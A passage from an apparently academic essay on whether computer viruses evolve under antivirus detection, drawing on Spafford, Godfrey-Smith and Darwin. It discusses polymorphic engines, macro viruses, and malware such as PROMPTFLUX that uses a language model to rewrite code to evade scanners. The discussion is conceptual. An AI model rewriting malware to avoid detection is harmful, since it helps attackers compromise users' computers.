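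Real detection pressure is also less uniform than the example assumes. Smith cites a 2012 McAfee estimate that about 83% of the world's computers had antivirus software. If the scanner ran on only that share of machines and copies landed at random, the missed share under full inheritance would reach 62% after five generations instead of 78%.

Another simplification is that every copy reproduces at the same time. Godfrey-Smith notes that many summaries of natural selection assume this, although it is literally true only of some organisms, such as annual plants. He imagines two types of organism that each split in two, but one does so in half the time. If the faster type splits every day, one individual has 1,024 descendants after ten days, compared with 32 for the slower type, even though individuals of both types leave two offspring.

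If one form of a virus copied itself faster than another, it would become more common even if scanners detected both equally often, and an analyst could wrongly attribute its spread to detection.

### Four claims about malware and detection

Saying that malware evolves to escape scanners can mean several things. It may mean only that people write mutation engines to evade them, which the Mutation Engine, Zmist, Simile and Storm's packer all support. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, calls the pattern of alteration in polymorphic viruses "ultimately a human product". Much the same is true of PROMPTFLUX, whose author wrote the request for new code, though not the language model.

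A stronger claim is that detection favours virus families with an engine over families without one. Smith seems to hold this view, since he writes that an engine changes a variant's fitness relative to others in its family. Spafford reports that by the early 1990s several polymorphic viruses had become quite widespread, and that virus writers had incorporated toolkits from bulletin boards into several viruses. At least one scanner of the period detected far fewer polymorphic viruses than ordinary ones.

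But despite its protection, 1260 hardly spread, and the Mutation Engine became a liability once scanners could recognise its output. Virus writers also chose which engines to adopt, so an engine could become common because they admired it, whether or not it helped their viruses survive. A fair test would compare how well otherwise similar viruses spread with and without an engine, and none of these histories includes that comparison. Sperl's experiment with the guard supports the claim under artificial conditions.

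Detection could also affect which forms persist without changing what an engine can produce. On a single machine this can happen even without inheritance, because copies that detection misses accumulate there. For the effect to carry over to new machines, copies have to resemble their parents, as they do in macro viruses and slow viruses. Storm's operators could have achieved something similar through private tests, but nobody has documented any. In the laboratory, Unit 42 used a detector's verdicts to choose which rewritten scripts to keep.

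No case demonstrates the most ambitious claim, that detection has produced a protection nobody wrote. The corrupted CIH variant escaped scanners, but there are no figures for how far it spread. Melissa.W spread after an accidental change of file format, but the format was only partly heritable, and nobody compared its spread with ordinary Melissa's. Some of Sperl's 2011 programs largely bypassed a guard after a mutation, but he did not find out how.

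### Whether computer viruses can evolve

Spafford considered whether computer viruses were a form of artificial life and concluded that no virus evolved in the usual sense of the word. He took evolution to mean a change in "function or attributes", and polymorphic viruses changed their structure at random but not what they did. Some PC viruses had more than a dozen variants, but he attributed these to programmers who wanted to avoid antivirus software or cause different damage.

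His definition doesn't settle the matter as clearly as he suggests, because being invisible to a scanner could reasonably count as an attribute, and it can change while a virus's function stays the same. His better argument was that only programmers changed computer viruses, whereas living things also change without anyone's help.

Spafford knew of one possible exception, a Macintosh virus whose two strains could combine into infections unlike either parent, though the results were usually "sterile". A few years later, macro viruses accidentally merged with each other or lost parts, and many of the results could still replicate, so programmers were no longer the only source of change.

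Spafford also doubted that an evolving virus was practical, because he expected it to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. Sperl's 2010 program fit in a file of only 6,144 bytes, including padding. Spafford may have been thinking of a virus that could work out useful changes for itself, whereas copying and random mutation take very little code. Sperl's programs did not develop any important new function.

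In *Computational Brittleness and the Evolution of Computer Viruses*, Agapow (1996) challenged another reason for dismissing evolution, the belief that almost any random change breaks a program. He studied similarities between working program sequences and concluded that programs were much less brittle than people expected. He thought a virus was unlikely to arise from nothing, but that existing viruses could feasibly evolve. Iliopoulos and colleagues also cite a 1993 paper in which he asked whether such evolution was inevitable.

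Macro viruses fit Agapow's prediction fairly well, since the new forms came from changes to viruses that already worked. But even if programs tolerate many changes, selection requires some of them to be useful, and there is no sign that Npad's later variants were progressively better at avoiding scanners.

### Reproduction and marginal cases

Spafford also questioned whether a virus reproduces itself, since the computer does the work. He compared a virus to the blueprints for a photocopier. Somebody could build the machine from the blueprints and then use it to copy them. He argued that if we count a virus as reproducing itself, we would have to count the blueprints too.

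Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, offers a more useful test. His initial definition of reproduction requires that a new individual exists, that one or more specific earlier individuals played the main causal role in producing it, and that parent and offspring are of the same kind. He contrasts reproduction with growth, with the appearance of individuals that have no definite parents, and with the production of artifacts. He argues for a permissive view in which reproduction comes in degrees.

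A virus arguably passes this test. The computer does the copying, but which code it copies depends on the virus that is running. Similarly, growers propagate Red Delicious apple trees, but the wood for each new tree comes from an earlier one, going back to a single tree in Iowa.

Storm's files, which came from the server, are closer to artifacts than to offspring. PROMPTFLUX is harder to classify. Its planned hourly replacement looks more like an individual changing over its lifetime than like reproduction. A copy on another drive would more clearly be offspring.

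When a virus infects a worm, the combination may reproduce as a unit. Godfrey-Smith discusses lichens, which are associations of fungi with algae or bacteria. Some lichens reproduce through packages that contain both partners, while in others the fungus produces spores that don't carry its partner. A worm that sends out copies carrying a virus spreads the pair like one of these packages. If scanners fail to recognise the combination, selection could favour the pair even though neither program has gained anything that would protect it alone.

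Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* arranges populations on a spectrum from "paradigm cases" of natural selection to "marginal cases", according to a review of the same title. A population's place on the spectrum depends partly on how much variation it has and how faithfully its members pass on their traits. A virus with the Mutation Engine has plenty of variation in its decryptors but passes none of it on. Macro viruses have both variation and faithful inheritance.

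Another feature to compare is whether small changes in a trait bring small changes in reproductive success. With a single signature they often don't, because changing one byte may be enough to evade detection, and further changes then bring no benefit. When many products are in use, a variant's chances of spreading depend on how many of them recognise it. A lineage could then improve in steps, as one change gets past one scanner and a later change another.

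Godfrey-Smith also considers how much an individual's success depends on its own character rather than on outside events such as a lightning strike. A copy of the malware that lands on a computer without antivirus software survives whatever its form. The more computers are unprotected, the more marginal the population becomes as a case of selection by detection.

Malware may also lack the competition expected of a paradigm Darwinian population. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that reproductive competition is a core attribute of paradigm cases. Two forms of a macro virus in different countries may never compete for a document, so by this standard even the best malware cases would be somewhat marginal. They could still undergo selection, since Lewontin's conditions do not require competition.

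### Deliberate and unintended selection

In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a definite goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep their best animals and alter the breed without meaning to. One of his examples of unconscious selection was two flocks of Leicester sheep that had been bred from the same stock for more than fifty years, without crossing, but had come to look like different varieties.

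A developer who tests versions of a program against scanners and keeps the ones that pass is practising methodical selection. Antivirus companies and their customers affect malware without intending to. Sperl remarks that antivirus programs could act as natural selection and "unwillingly" speed up evolution. Unlike Darwin's sheep farmers, who kept the animals they valued, these companies and customers are left with the copies they would most like to remove. In that respect they are more like predators that overlook well-camouflaged prey.

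Godfrey-Smith holds that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, because choice and preference play a part in many cases that people call natural. On his view, Storm's operators could have selected decryptors even if they did so deliberately.

### Rewriting by a language model

When a language model rewrites malware to avoid detection, the variation it produces is not random. Some definitions of natural selection would exclude this case for that reason, but Godfrey-Smith's does not require randomness. He argues that selection can act on variation that tends in a useful direction, although selection may then explain less of the outcome.

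The earlier example can show how much less. Suppose 60% of a language model's rewrites escape the scanner, whatever version the model started from. If every copy gets an entirely new form, 60% of each generation escapes, and the scanner's removals have no lasting effect on that share. If half the copies keep their parent's form, the share settles at about 72%, with rewriting accounting for 60 points and selection for 12. With the undirected engine in the original example, rewriting accounted for 10 points and selection for 15.

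But asking a model for code that evades scanners does not guarantee that its changes will help. If the model tends to use techniques that defenders already know well, as Hutchins found, its changes might work less well than random ones.

It is easier to tell engineered protection from selected protection if we ask separately how a change arose and why it persisted. Suppose a language model disguises part of a script at its user's request and also swaps two lines for no particular reason. If scanners miss the new version because of the disguise, the protection is engineered, but if they miss it because of the new line order, and copies with that order then multiply while others disappear, the protection is selected, even though a language model made the change.

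Somebody who asks a language model for a disguise has engineered the result, even though the model wrote it, in much the same sense that Dark Avenger engineered his decryptors. He never saw most of the decryptors that his engine produced, but they existed because he had built a tool to produce them.

By the same reasoning, PROMPTFLUX's planned disguises would have been mostly designed, while the protection in Unit 42's laboratory test was partly designed and partly selected.

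### Evidence that is still missing

To show that detection had selected a protective trait, analysts would first have to trace the trait to a copying error, a merger between programs or an incidental effect of rewriting. They can sometimes do this with macro viruses, because a programmer is unlikely to have written a garbled line on purpose. It would be harder with code from a language model unless the request that produced it had also survived.

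The trait's timing would help distinguish selection from a programmer's response. If the trait was selected, a few copies should have had it before scanners had a signature for the ordinary form, and their share should have grown afterwards. A programmer's countermeasure would more likely first appear after the signature. Early copies with the trait would not be conclusive on their own, though, because the programmer might have anticipated the signature.

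Analysts would also need evidence of descent. If the trait was inherited, copies that have it should also share features that don't affect detection, such as harmless mutations. One of the six files that Sperl compared, for example, differed greatly from the other five but was closer to the ancestor than any of them, which suggests that its line had split off early. If a trait instead appeared in several distantly related lines at once, an author or a server would be a more likely source.

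A trait that arose by accident and spread by inheritance might still owe its success to chance or faster copying rather than to evading the scanner. Analysts could check this by comparing machines that ran the scanner with similar machines that did not. If detection selected the trait, it should become more common only where the scanner was removing copies without it, and it should lose its advantage once the scanner's makers added a signature for it. That pattern would be hard to explain in any other way.

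Existing records are poorly suited to such comparisons. Smith points out that estimates of malware infections often rely on reports from antivirus products, which probably overrepresent some groups of users and miss people without up-to-date protection. Scanners also fail to report the copies that matter most here, so a form that has been spreading for months may look new when scanners first get a signature for it.

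Archives that keep files whether or not a scanner has flagged them, such as old backups and stored email attachments, could solve part of this problem. Analysts could search them with a signature written later to learn when the form first appeared and how common it was before scanners could recognise it.
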